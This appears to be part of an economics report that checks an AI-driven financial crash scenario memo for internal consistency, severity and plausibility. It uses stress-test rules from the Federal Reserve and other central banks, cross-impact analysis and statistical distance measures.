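The link from loan losses to forced sales is the step in the memo's crash that would have to be much stronger than current data show. The software loans exist, and better AI could plausibly ruin many of the borrowers, but there is much less evidence that the loans' holders would have to sell large amounts at once.

Markets had a mild test in early 2026. The BIS reports that software companies' shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. Shares in business development companies, listed funds that lend to private firms, fell by about 10%, and the funds with the most software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with the least. Investors in some large private credit funds asked for their money back, and several managers refused. Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as 'manageable' risks* (2026) quotes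 the Federal Reserve as saying in May that the risks to stability from further withdrawals looked "limited and manageable", although some borrowers might find credit harder to get. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that weaknesses in several markets, including private credit, had amplified some price moves, but that spillovers between markets were limited.

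That is reassuring about a shock of this size, but far less so about the memo's shock, in which the borrowers default. Insurers have less room for error than usual, because leverage at the largest life insurers is well into the top quarter of its historical range, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). In the memo, insurers have also passed risks to affiliates in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so nobody can tell who will bear the losses. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the international Financial Stability Board, has warned that the opacity of these markets could set off a wider loss of confidence (Bloomberg Tax, *One-Off Hits Threaten Confidence in Private Credit, Bailey Warns*, 2026). Investors who can't see which funds hold the bad loans may try to leave all of them.

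The Bank of England's second system-wide exercise, on private markets, should provide better evidence. The Bank says over 40 firms have volunteered, including Apollo, Blackstone and KKR. They again answer in two rounds, and the Bank plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) includes several of the memo's events. Fear of AI pushes down the value of software companies, investors try to withdraw more from some funds than the funds have offered to pay out, and a large life insurer with many private investments suffers heavy losses. The cause is different, however. Trade breaks down, energy prices soar, and the Bank of England's interest rate reaches 7%, whereas rates fall in the memo. UK unemployment peaks at 7.5%. The scenario given to the firms already includes the insurer's losses, so the exercise can show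 how others would react to a stricken insurer but not how likely software defaults are to cause such losses. The insurers taking part are British and do not include Athene.

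## Checking that a scenario's numbers agree with each other

A scenario can be impossible even when every step in it is believable, if two of its figures can't both be true in the same economy. A consistency check looks for such conflicts. It needs little data and doesn't require estimating how likely the scenario is, so it makes sense to run it early.

The checker lists every number, date and government action in the scenario and goes through the list three times. The first pass covers arithmetic and accounting, which must hold in any economy. The second compares the figures with known relations between variables, such as how much different groups spend. An author may assume that such a relation changes but should say why. In the third pass, the checker looks at whether the events and policies are consistent with each other. When something fails, the checker finds the smallest extra assumption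 that would fix it and considers whether that assumption is consistent with the rest of the scenario.

### Unemployment, share prices and benefit claims

Most of the simple arithmetic in Citrini Research's memo works.

| Figures in the memo | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million job openings and 1.7 unemployed people per opening, October 2026 | 5.5 × 1.7 = 9.35 million, in a labor force of 170.5 million | Passes; implies 5.5% unemployment |
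| A 57% fall in the S&P 500 from 8,000, to about 3,500 | 8,000 × 0.43 = 3,440 | Passes |
| A "four-decade" fall in the labor share, 1974 to 2024 | 2024 − 1974 = 50 years | Small slip |
| 487,000 benefit claims in 2027, the most since April 2020 | Weekly claims stayed above that level until spring 2021 | Wrong date |

The last two errors don't affect the story. The first row is useful because it gives a second unemployment rate besides the 10.2% at the end. Unemployment would rise from 4.4% in February 2026 to 5.5% in October, then by 0.24 percentage points a month until June 2028. That monthly increase is about the same as in the last financial crisis. The combination of job openings and unemployment is also realistic, since the US had about 5.4 million openings and unemployment of about 5.5% in the spring of 2015.

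The 5.5% figure is harder to reconcile with the mood the memo describes. Since the Second World War, a rise of more than a point in eight months has almost always meant a recession. In the memo, share prices peak that same month, and people are still reassured because the headline rate "did not blow out". Investors might ignore such a rise if profits were booming, but Citrini Research probably didn't notice that its figures implied one.

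### Does total pay fall?

The labor share in the memo drops from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. That is 2.5 points a year, about sixteen times as fast as in the previous fifty years. But a smaller share of a larger economy can still be more money. The identity to use is

total pay = labor share × nominal GDP

where nominal GDP is the value of everything the economy produces, in current dollars. Total pay stays the same if nominal GDP grows by a factor of 56/46, or 1.217. So pay falls in dollars only if the economy grew by less than about 22% over the four years, or 5% a year.

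Citrini Research describes growth before the crash as "mid-to-high single-digit", which is at or above that threshold. The answer depends on nominal growth after the crash, but Citrini Research gives no figure for that.

| Nominal GDP growth from 2024 to 2028 | GDP | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 7% every year | +31% | +8% |
| 5% every year | +22% | No change |
| 5%, then 7%, then none for two years | +12% | −8% |

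The third row fits the memo best. Unemployment was about 4% in 2024, so a rate of 10.2% means 6% or 7% fewer people in work if the labor force stays the same size. Average pay per job would then be about 1% lower than in 2024, and lower still after inflation, as in the memo. In the first row, average pay would be 15% higher. The memo's claim about pay is therefore consistent with its other numbers, but only if there is a recession as well as a falling labor share.

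*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to infer lower wages from a lower labor share. In its model, AI reduces the labor share whenever firms can substitute it for workers fairly easily, but it reduces wages only if substitution is much easier than that. The paper's estimates lie between these two thresholds, where wages rise, but more slowly than output.

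A reader can check the scenario's income figures against its tax receipts. If official projections had pay and profits each growing 4% a year from 2024, pay in the third row ends up 21% below projection and other income 18% above. If 70% of federal revenue comes from taxes on pay and the rest rises and falls with other income, total revenue is about 9% below projection. The memo's figure is 12%. The higher tax rates on highly paid people and the loss of capital gains in a crash could easily explain the extra three points.

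### Is "the output still there"?

In the memo's scenario, real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) has fallen for two quarters by the second quarter of 2027. Yet Citrini Research writes that in 2028 "the output is still there" but no longer passes through households. Both can be true if the quote refers to the level of output. An economy that grew 2%, then 4%, and then shrank 2% would still produce about 4% more than at the start.

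The phrase is wrong if it means that output kept rising while spending collapsed. Citadel Securities made that objection in general terms, and the memo's figures show how large the shortfall would be. Consumers account for 70% of GDP in the memo, so if they cut their spending by 3%, demand falls by 2.1% of GDP, and other spending has to rise by the same amount to keep output level. The obvious candidate is AI investment, which Citadel Securities put at $650 billion a year in February 2026, or 2% of GDP, and which would have to double. But the largest data-center owners in the memo spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Even $800 billion would exceed the February figure by only about 0.5% of GDP, minus whatever is spent on imported chips. Output would therefore fall unless exports or government spending made up the difference.

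The memo's output figures have a second problem, on the production side. Growth in output is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. If unemployment rises from 5.5% to 10.2% in 20 months, employment shrinks by about 3% a year. In the memo, productivity rises at rates unseen since the 1950s. If productivity grew by 4% a year, for example, output would grow by about 1% a year despite the layoffs, and there would be no recession.

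To get one in the first half of 2027, hours would have to fall at an annual rate of more than 4%. If average hours per worker stay the same, that means losing over 3 million jobs in six months, yet claims for benefits in the scenario surge only in the third quarter. It would be simpler to assume that productivity stalled for those two quarters, as can happen when firms lose sales faster than they cut staff. This would change little else in the story, but AI would no longer have made the economy more productive every quarter.

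An accounting identity can show that a scenario's figures are inconsistent, but not which figure to change. Economic Forces' *Never Reason from an Accounting Identity, Redux* (2026) warns that accounting "does not explain anything". For example, more government spending need not raise GDP, because consumption or investment might fall in response.

Authors can avoid most of these conflicts by doing the accounting first. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds its model on "stock-flow-consistent" accounts, in which every payment is somebody's income and every debt is somebody's asset. It includes foreigners as a separate group, so profits that leave the country are still counted. A scenario's author could do something similar in a spreadsheet with columns for workers, owners, AI suppliers, the government and the rest of the world. If a row doesn't add up to zero, some money is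 unaccounted for. Models of this type often have too many adjustable numbers, so the paper also tests which ones most affect its results.

### Who stops spending

Known relations are less strict than identities. The most important one in the memo is that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. White-collar workers do 75% of that spending, so job losses among average earners in that group would explain a fall of only 1.5%.

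Citrini Research writes in its memo that the top tenth of earners do just over half of all consumer spending, or about five times the average per person. If discretionary spending divides the same way and everyone in the top tenth does office work, they would hold a fifth of office jobs and do about half of discretionary spending. Office workers' total share is 75%, so the other office workers, who are 40% of the workforce, would do the remaining 25%, or about 0.6 times the average each.

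A 2% fall in office employment is 1% of all jobs. If a share p of the lost jobs belonged to top earners, and everyone who lost a job stopped discretionary spending completely, then

fall in discretionary spending = 5p + 0.625(1 − p) percent

If p is 20%, which is the top earners' share of office jobs, the fall is 1.5%, as before. A fall of 3% requires p to be 54%, and a fall of 4% requires 77%. Even at 54%, top earners would lose their jobs at nearly five times the rate of other office workers. The memo says that losses are concentrated among the highly paid, but it doesn't explain such an extreme pattern, and Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs.

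Caution among people who keep their jobs explains the drop more easily. If the lost jobs were typical ones, the other 98% of office workers would have to cut their discretionary spending by 2% to reach the memo's 3%, or by 3.4% to reach its 4%. People who fear for their jobs could easily cut back that much, and in the memo they are saving more by February 2027. The 3% to 4% is therefore consistent with the memo's other numbers, as long as its author attributes much of the drop to fear.

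The timing is also more consistent than one might expect. Laid-off professionals in the memo live on savings for two or three quarters, so a drop in spending in early 2027 has to come mostly from jobs lost in 2026. The implied rise in unemployment between February and October 2026 is 1.75 million people, or about 2% of the country's 80 million office jobs. In the memo, a loss of that size cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. The effect may be too small, though. If discretionary purchases are 40% of consumer spending, the cut lowers GDP by only about 1%, which is enough for a recession if growth had already slowed but not in the middle of a boom.

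### What the Federal Reserve and Congress are doing

Governments are part of the economy, so an author who leaves them out is still making an assumption about them. The checker should write down what each authority does at each stage and why.

The memo dismisses interest rate cuts but never states what the Federal Reserve did. In 2008 the Fed cut its main rate almost to zero before unemployment reached 8%. High inflation could stop it from doing so again, but the memo warns of falling prices. This suggests that the Fed cut rates sharply and that the cuts failed. In that case the scenario should show low mortgage rates and low government borrowing costs alongside the falling house and share prices, and explain why the cuts helped so little.

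The memo's account of Congress is harder to check. It attributes Congress's failure to act by June 2028, five months before a presidential election, to party conflict, lobbying and worry about deficits. It is also inconsistent about timing. It first describes the government as only "starting to consider proposals", but later says the administration recognized the nature of the crisis early and was already looking at bipartisan proposals.

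In February 2008, also an election year, a Republican president and a Democratic Congress agreed on tax rebates when unemployment was about 5%. That October, a month before the vote, they agreed on a $700 billion bank rescue. A slow government response at first would be believable. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports that Bloomberg asked Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, about the memo the week it came out, and judging by the headline, he was not alarmed. But officials who doubt a crisis when unemployment is 4.4% usually change their minds well before it reaches 10%. Inaction on this scale is possible, but it is the part of the memo that most needs its own explanation.

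### Scenarios without numbers

Barr's three paths contain no figures for jobs, and Warsh's contain almost none, so there is little arithmetic to check. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, checks such scenarios by scoring how each part affects the others. As Weimer-Jehle (2009) explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, the analyst picks a few factors, called descriptors, and gives each two or more possible states. Experts then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, these scores can also come from published research or an experienced analyst's estimates.

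Here is a small example for AI and jobs. Each row shows how the state on the left affects the states along the top. The scores are invented, but each has a reason. Falling employment speeds up adoption because firms tend to automate in slowdowns, and it puts pressure on politicians to act. A strong policy response includes support for hiring and a tax on AI, which slows adoption a little.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption | Weak response | Strong response | Jobs hold up | Jobs fall |
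|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow adoption** | | | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| **Fast adoption** | | | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| **Weak response** | 0 | 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Strong response** | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Jobs hold up** | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | | |
| **Jobs fall** | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | | |

A scenario picks one state for each factor. To test it, add up the scores in the chosen rows, column by column:

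score of a state = sum of the effects on it from the chosen states of all the other factors

The scenario is consistent if every chosen state scores at least as high as the alternatives for the same factor. The Citrini Research memo combines fast adoption, a weak response and falling jobs:

| Factor | Chosen state | Alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Fast: 0 + 2 = +2 | Slow: 0 − 2 = −2 | Consistent |
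| Response | Weak: 0 − 2 = −2 | Strong: 0 + 2 = +2 | Inconsistent by 4 |
| Employment | Fall: 2 + 0 = +2 | Hold up: −2 + 0 = −2 | Consistent |

The problem is the government's response, as it was in the check by hand. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent. In one, adoption is slow, jobs hold up and the government does little. In the other, adoption is fast, jobs fall and the government responds strongly, but not enough to stop the losses.

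The memo's version becomes consistent if the analyst adds party conflict as a fourth factor, with a score of +2 for a weak response and −2 for a strong one. These scores produce a tie, which is just enough for consistency. Anyone defending the memo therefore has to believe that party conflict restrains Congress at least as much as mass unemployment pushes it to act. Other scores matter as much. If a strong response supported jobs at +3 instead of +1, the combination of fast adoption, strong response and falling jobs would no longer be consistent either.

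The method isn't needed for eight combinations, but the number grows quickly as factors are added. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another, and each may agree, disagree or have no opinion. Two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used 15 factors with three states each to study Germany's energy transition, which makes over 14 million combinations. An AI model playing five experts supplied the scores. Ross and Ross then changed the scores at random many times and counted how often a scenario remained consistent, which is a sensible precaution when the scores are guesses. However, the five simulated experts may well share the same mistakes because one model played them all.

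Ross and Ross also caution that a scenario can pass this test and still not make a coherent story. The method looks for combinations that stay stable under a fixed set of influences, so it handles sudden breaks in those influences badly. Citrini Research's central claim is that AI breaks one of them, the old link between new technology and new jobs, so an analyst would have to score the matrix twice, once with the link and once without it.

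The method has exposed weaknesses in a much more influential set of scenarios, the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published in 2000 and presented as equally plausible. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored them for consistency and found that the four main storylines differed widely. They also found that the set included too few scenarios in which the world kept relying heavily on coal and other carbon-rich fuels.

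The *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes Schweizer's earlier thesis work on the same scenarios, which found that such high-carbon futures were perfectly consistent and stayed so when the judgments changed. Some could exceed the emissions in the published set. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent once she assumed a stronger influence from global environmental policy. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one. At the time, actual emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered, but their growth slowed in the following decade.

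The published AI scenarios may have a similar gap. In the small matrix, the only consistent future with fast adoption includes a strong government response, but none of the scenarios from Korinek and Suh to Warsh develops such a response in its main version.

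## How severe a scenario should be

Even a consistent scenario can be too mild to expose a weakness, or so harsh that no bank or budget could survive it. No formula gives the right severity, so supervisors have to choose it. Banks care about the choice because a harsher scenario makes them hold more capital. The Financial Services Forum (2025), which lobbies for the largest US banks, argues that higher capital requirements can raise borrowing costs and slow growth. The Federal Reserve limits disputes over severity by publishing rules for setting the main variables.

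### The Federal Reserve's rules

*Measuring the Severity of Stress-Test Scenarios* (Durdu, Edge and Schwindt, 2017) explains that the Federal Reserve starts with a rise in unemployment of three to five percentage points, typically four. If that leaves the peak below 10%, the Fed raises the peak to 10%. Unemployment was 4.5% at the end of 2025, so a typical rise would have produced a peak of 8.5%. The 10% floor increased the rise to 5.5 points.

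The floor makes the shock larger when times are good. Banks tend to lend most freely when unemployment is low and prices are rising, so a scenario that always added four points to unemployment would be mildest just as risks were building up. Likewise, the rules for asset prices make share prices fall further if they have recently risen a lot, and house prices fall further if they are high relative to incomes. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed proposed similar guides for seven more variables in 2025. Most of these give a range, such as a fall of 30% to 45% for commercial property. In 2026 the Fed generally chose values about a third of the way from the harshest end of the range to the mildest.

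In the resulting scenario, share prices fall 58% by the third quarter of 2026, with two-thirds of the drop in the first three months. Unemployment peaks a year later. By the end of 2027, house prices are down about 30% and commercial property prices 39%. The Fed calculates the fall in GDP, 4.6%, from the unemployment path rather than choosing it separately, using Okun's law, the usual relation between unemployment and output.

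Someone writing an AI scenario could borrow the rules for asset prices but should be wary of Okun's law, which links rising unemployment to falling output. In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs because firms are producing less. If AI does the work instead, unemployment could rise without a fall in output.

### The 2026 results and the September reforms

The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in the 2026 test. Losses in the test totaled $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. The banks' combined ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

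Capital fell less than in 2025, even though loan losses were higher, because the banks earned more interest. A small fall in capital can therefore reflect good earnings rather than a mild scenario. The Federal Reserve (2019) cautions that no single measure of severity is perfect, though journalists usually judge a test by how many banks fail it.

The test normally determines each large bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. For a bank whose ratio fell by 1.6 points and whose dividends were worth 0.5 points, the sum is 2.1%, so the minimum would apply, and it would still apply in a slightly harsher scenario.

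On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Once averaging begins in 2028, a bank whose tests implied a buffer of 2.5% one year and 4.5% the next would have to hold 3.5%. It would have to hold 4.5% only if the following test also implied 4.5%. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to the Chinese-language news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍).

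The new process also applies to the proposed scenarios for 2027. If they start from November's unemployment rate of 4.0%, unemployment must rise six points to reach the 10% floor, half a point more than in 2026.

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who described three paths for AI, cast the only vote against the reforms. Barr (2025) had already given ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He called the proposed 2026 scenario "at the low end of stressfulness" compared with earlier ones. He also calculated that new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, worth roughly $115 billion. That is a large change compared with the total fall in the capital ratio in the 2026 test, which was 1.6 points. The Fed replied that changes to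 its revenue model would largely cancel this out, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

Barr also worries that banks will study the published models and buy assets whose risks the models understate. Public comment may also push severity down over time, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them. Bank trade groups counter that outside scrutiny makes the test more accurate. Both could be right, since comments might correct real errors, but mostly those that cost banks money.

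In the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), Juan Matias De Lucchi calls for a scenario in which costs push up inflation and interest rates stay high while unemployment rises. In the test's recession, the short-term rate instead drops to 0.1% within six months. He points out that the projected fall in capital has shrunk from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6, mainly because high rates have raised banks' projected income. But high rates also reduce the value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, and the test captures little of that loss.

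His case is strong, although the Fed does apply a sudden rise in interest rates to the trading positions of the banks with the largest trading desks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after higher rates cut the value of its bonds, before the Fed had begun to include it in the annual test. The objection also matters for AI, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model AI could leave the central bank facing weak hiring and high inflation together. A bank tested only against falling rates would be poorly prepared for that.

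### A score from 0 to 100

To compare scenarios with past crises, Durdu and colleagues put each variable on a common scale. The average mild recession scores 0 and the recession of 2007 to 2009 scores 100:

score = 100 × (scenario − mild average) / (2007–09 value − mild average)

Unemployment peaked at an average of 6.9% around the two mild recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, and at 9.9% after the financial crisis. A scenario scores 0 if unemployment peaks at 6.9% and 100 if it peaks at 9.9%, so a peak of 8.4% scores 50. Scores can go above 100 or below 0. The rise in unemployment has a separate score, because a rate of 10% is a bigger shock to an economy that started at 4% than to one that started at 8%.

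Figueres and colleagues at the European Central Bank adapted the index for the euro area. Their scale runs from 0 for the average mild episode to 100 for the worst on record. They also score how far each variable departs from the baseline, and in one version they give more weight to the variables that reduce banks' capital most. By these measures, the EU's 2023 and 2025 scenarios were the harshest so far. Someone testing a state's unemployment insurance fund could instead give unemployment a lot of weight and share prices almost none.

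The table applies the original American scale to Citrini Research's memo and the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, with scores in brackets. The memo's rise in unemployment starts from 4.4% in February 2026.

| Variable | Citrini memo | Federal Reserve, 2026 | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment | 5.8 points (122) | 5.5 points (113) | 5.1 points (100) |
| Peak unemployment | 10.2% (110) | 10% (103) | 9.9% (100) |
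| Fall in real GDP | Not given | 4.6% (111) | 4.2% (100) |
| Fall in share prices | 38% (69) | 58% (133) | 48% (100) |
| Fall in house prices | 8% to 11% in three cities (64 at most) | 30% (101) | 30% (100) |
| Fall in commercial property prices | Not given | 39% (no scale) | 39% (no scale) |
| Rise in risky companies' extra borrowing cost | Not given | 4.7 points (108) | 4.4 points (100) |
| Peak of the VIX, an index of share price volatility | Not given | 72 (78) | 81 (100) |

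The memo's scenario has slightly worse unemployment than the Federal Reserve's, but much smaller falls in share and house prices. Its house price score of 64 overstates its severity for two reasons. The score assumes that house prices did as badly across the whole country as in San Francisco. Also, a scenario with flat prices already scores about 42, because house prices rose in dollar terms during the two milder housing downturns in the index.

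But the memo ends mid-crisis. If the mortgage market broke and share prices fell by 57%, as Citrini Research fears, the score for shares would rise to 130, almost the same as the Federal Reserve's. As written, the memo is a severe test of the labor market and a moderate one of asset prices.

The missing GDP figure matters most. A fall of about 5% would match the memo's score for the rise in unemployment, but Citrini Research writes that "the output is still there". A fall of only 1% would score 11 and make the average of the three measures of real activity 81. That average would make the memo's scenario look like a somewhat milder version of 2008, even though it describes a worse labor market and a much smaller loss of output. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the average for AI scenarios.

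The severity score also depends on the crisis used as the benchmark. On the American scale, 10.2% unemployment scores 110 because the 2008 crisis defines 100. If 100 meant the worst postwar peak through 2009, which was 10.7% in 1982, the same figure would score 87. Extending the period to include the second quarter of 2020, when unemployment averaged 13.0%, would lower the score to 54. An author who reports a severity score should name the crisis that defines 100.

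### Growth-at-risk

An index based on past crises doesn't account for economic conditions at the start of the scenario. A second method, growth-at-risk, compares the scenario with the bad outcomes that seem possible given the current state of the economy.

An ordinary regression estimates average GDP growth given, say, the level of stress in financial markets. Growth-at-risk uses quantile regression, which can estimate the growth rate that the economy has a 5% chance of falling below. Suppose that rate is −1% when markets are calm and −5% when they are in turmoil. A scenario in which GDP shrinks by 3% or more would then have less than a 5% chance of occurring in a calm year but more than a 5% chance in a turbulent one.

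Figueres and colleagues measured financial stress along the path of each EU scenario, using 13 indicators from the bond, share, currency and money markets. They then estimated the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles of GDP and compared the scenario's GDP path with them. The 2023 and 2025 paths were both in the lower tail but within the model's range of possible outcomes. The 2025 path was further into the tail, partly because the 2023 scenario started when markets were already under stress and the range of bad outcomes was wider. Related methods that estimate the joint probability of several variables belong with the tests of plausibility.

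Growth-at-risk could rank AI scenarios wrongly because it measures only GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. By this measure, that would be one of the best outcomes ever recorded. An author could run the same kind of regression on unemployment or total pay, but the estimates would still come from recessions that AI did not cause.

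### Why debt makes the same shock worse

Two households each earn $60,000 a year and lose a tenth of it. The first pays $6,000 a year on its debts, so its spending money drops from $54,000 to $48,000, or 11%. The second pays $24,000, so its spending money drops from $36,000 to $30,000, or 17%. Shops near the second household lose a larger share of their sales, although both households lost the same income. The second household is also more likely to default, which starts the credit problems described earlier.

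To measure this effect, Figueres and colleagues used a model in which shocks spread differently depending on debt, credit growth and asset prices. They found the shocks needed to produce the GDP path in the EU's 2025 scenario, then applied them to the riskier conditions of earlier years. GDP ended up 0.9 points lower than in the actual 2023 scenario and 3.0 points lower than in the 2021 one. The 2025 scenario therefore had the harshest shocks of the three, because the economy was sturdier and it took bigger shocks to do similar damage.

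A severity score for unemployment or GDP therefore measures the damage, not the size of the AI shock that caused it. A modest wave of layoffs might be enough to push unemployment to 10.2% if households, funds and insurers owe a lot, but it would take a much larger wave if they owe little. In the memo's scenario, highly leveraged life insurers would be more likely than mortgages to amplify the shock.

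### What a peak rate leaves out

Durdu and colleagues acknowledge that their index uses only the worst value of each variable and does not account for how long it lasts. One simple remedy is to add up the extra unemployment over time. A rate one percentage point above its starting level for a year counts as one point-year, which in today's labor force means about 1.7 million more people out of work for a year.

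The first three rows below use the Federal Reserve's quarterly figures and cover 13 quarters, the length of its scenario. The last row covers only the memo's 28 months and uses straight lines between the memo's unemployment figures, including the 5.5% implied for October 2026.

| Episode | Peak rate | Extra unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 crisis, from early 2008 | 9.9% | 11.3 point-years |
| Pandemic, from early 2020 | 13.0% | 6.3 point-years |
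| Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario | 10.0% | 13.7 point-years |
| Citrini memo, to June 2028 | 10.2% | About 6 point-years |

The pandemic had by far the highest peak in unemployment, but it caused little more than half as much total unemployment as the financial crisis over the same length of time. The gap is wider over a longer period, because unemployment after the financial crisis did not return to its 2007 level until late 2016. By then the total had reached 22 point-years.

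Unemployment peaks higher in the memo than in the Federal Reserve's scenario, but the memo's total is less than half as large because unemployment rises slowly and the scenario ends at the peak. Each further year at 10.2% would add 5.8 point-years. If the rate never fell, the memo's total would pass that of the entire 2008 crisis in the spring of 2031. The severity of this scenario therefore depends far more on whether the jobs come back than on whether unemployment peaks at 9% or 11%, and the memo has no figures for after June 2028. The Federal Reserve's scenario has unemployment falling to 8% by early 2029. An AI scenario should likewise continue for several years after the peak and state the rate at which unemployed people find work.

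A national unemployment rate also doesn't show which workers lost their jobs. In 2010 about 15% of American adults without a high school diploma were unemployed, compared with about 5% of those with a bachelor's degree. In the memo, the losses fall mainly on people with degrees. If ten million people lost jobs that paid $40,000 a year, they would lose $400 billion in annual pay. The unemployment rate would rise by the same amount if those jobs paid $100,000, but the lost pay would be $1 trillion. Income tax receipts would fall much further in the higher-paid case, while the cost of unemployment benefits would rise proportionally less than pay, because states cap the payments.

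The location of the losses also matters. If house prices fell by 25% in cities with a fifth of the country's housing wealth and stayed flat everywhere else, the national index would be down only 5%. A recent buyer with a 20% down payment would still have equity after a 5% fall but would owe more than the house was worth after a 25% fall. Barr complained, among other things, that the Fed's proposed mortgage model no longer let losses vary by region. Such a model could project small losses for the memo's scenario even if lenders in San Francisco and Seattle were failing.

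### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Supervisors have been badly wrong about severity before. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought or guaranteed a large part of American mortgages, had to pass a stress test that Congress ordered in 1992 and their regulator wrote. The test covered a hypothetical ten-year period of heavy mortgage losses and large interest rate changes. Both companies were still passing in 2008, but the government took them over that September and had put in nearly $190 billion by 2012.

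In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found two main faults in the test. The regulator never updated its statistical model of mortgage defaults while the rule was in force, even though lending standards changed greatly. Its scenario also assumed too small a fall in house prices. Either fault would have made the companies look safer than they were.

An index that rates a scenario's severity against past downturns would not have helped much before the housing crash. In the data from Durdu and colleagues, house prices fell relative to incomes during the two housing downturns before 2005 but rose in dollars, by 27% and 10%. Against that record, a scenario in which dollar prices stopped rising would have counted as the worst ever, but prices actually fell 30%. AI scenarios have the same problem because the record contains no episode in which software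 replaced office workers quickly.

The mortgage regulator's frozen model also gives some support to Barr's fear that public consultation will make the Fed slow to change its models. The comparison isn't exact, since the Fed will review its models every year and the mortgage regulator did not. But Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the consultation had already led the Fed to leave banks' buffers at outdated levels instead of using the 2026 results.

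### April 2020

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario in which unemployment rose to 10% by the third quarter of 2021. Two months later the actual rate was above 14%. GDP fell by about 9% in the first half of 2020, twice the fall in the Fed's 2026 scenario.

Yet the banks suffered little damage, because much of the rest of the scenario did not happen. Congress sent households so much money that their real disposable income rose by about 10% in the second quarter. Share prices were back above their pre-pandemic level by September, and house prices rose by 10% over the year. About 18 million of the 23 million people unemployed in April were on temporary layoff, and many returned to work within months.

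So unemployment could exceed 10%, and that figure alone was not enough to predict what banks would lose. A government that acts quickly can protect incomes even when unemployment is far above the memo's figure, so the memo's assumption of no action until 2028 is one of the main reasons its scenario is so severe. But the 2020 recovery also depended on employers wanting the same people back, and a firm that had given their work to AI would not want them back.

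The Fed responded to the pandemic by running three more scenarios in June 2020, in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%. The actual quarterly peak was 13.0%.

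## Measuring plausibility with historical data

In Citrini Research's memo, unemployment reaches 10.2% while productivity grows at rates not seen since the 1950s. A severity score rates each figure separately, so it doesn't show whether the two could easily occur together. That depends partly on how they have moved together in the past.

### The Mahalanobis distance

A standard deviation measures how far a variable typically strays from its average. US unemployment has averaged a little under 6% since 1948, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, so a rate of 10.2% is between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations above average.

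The Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to several variables at once. A combination lies farther from average if its variables are more extreme, or if they have moved in directions that don't usually go together. The formula is

distance = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

where r lists the scenario's values, μ lists the averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two variables that are x and y standard deviations from average, with a correlation of ρ, it simplifies to

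squared distance = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose productivity growth is 2 standard deviations above average and unemployment is 3 standard deviations above. The correlations in the table are illustrative, not estimated. The last column assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Correlation | Squared distance | Chance of something at least as unusual |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 17.8 / 0.84 = 21.2 | 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000 |
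| 0 | 13 / 1 = 13 | 0.15%, or 1 in 670 |
| +0.4 | 8.2 / 0.84 = 9.8 | 0.76%, or 1 in 130 |

The same two figures are about 300 times as likely in the last row as in the first. Unemployment alone contributes 9 to the squared distance in every row, and the rest depends on how surprising the productivity figure is given the unemployment figure. With a correlation of −0.4, unemployment 3 standard deviations above average would imply expected productivity growth 1.2 standard deviations below average. The scenario puts it 2 above, which adds 12.2 to the squared distance. With a correlation of +0.4, expected productivity growth would be 1.2 above average, so the scenario's figure adds only 0.8.

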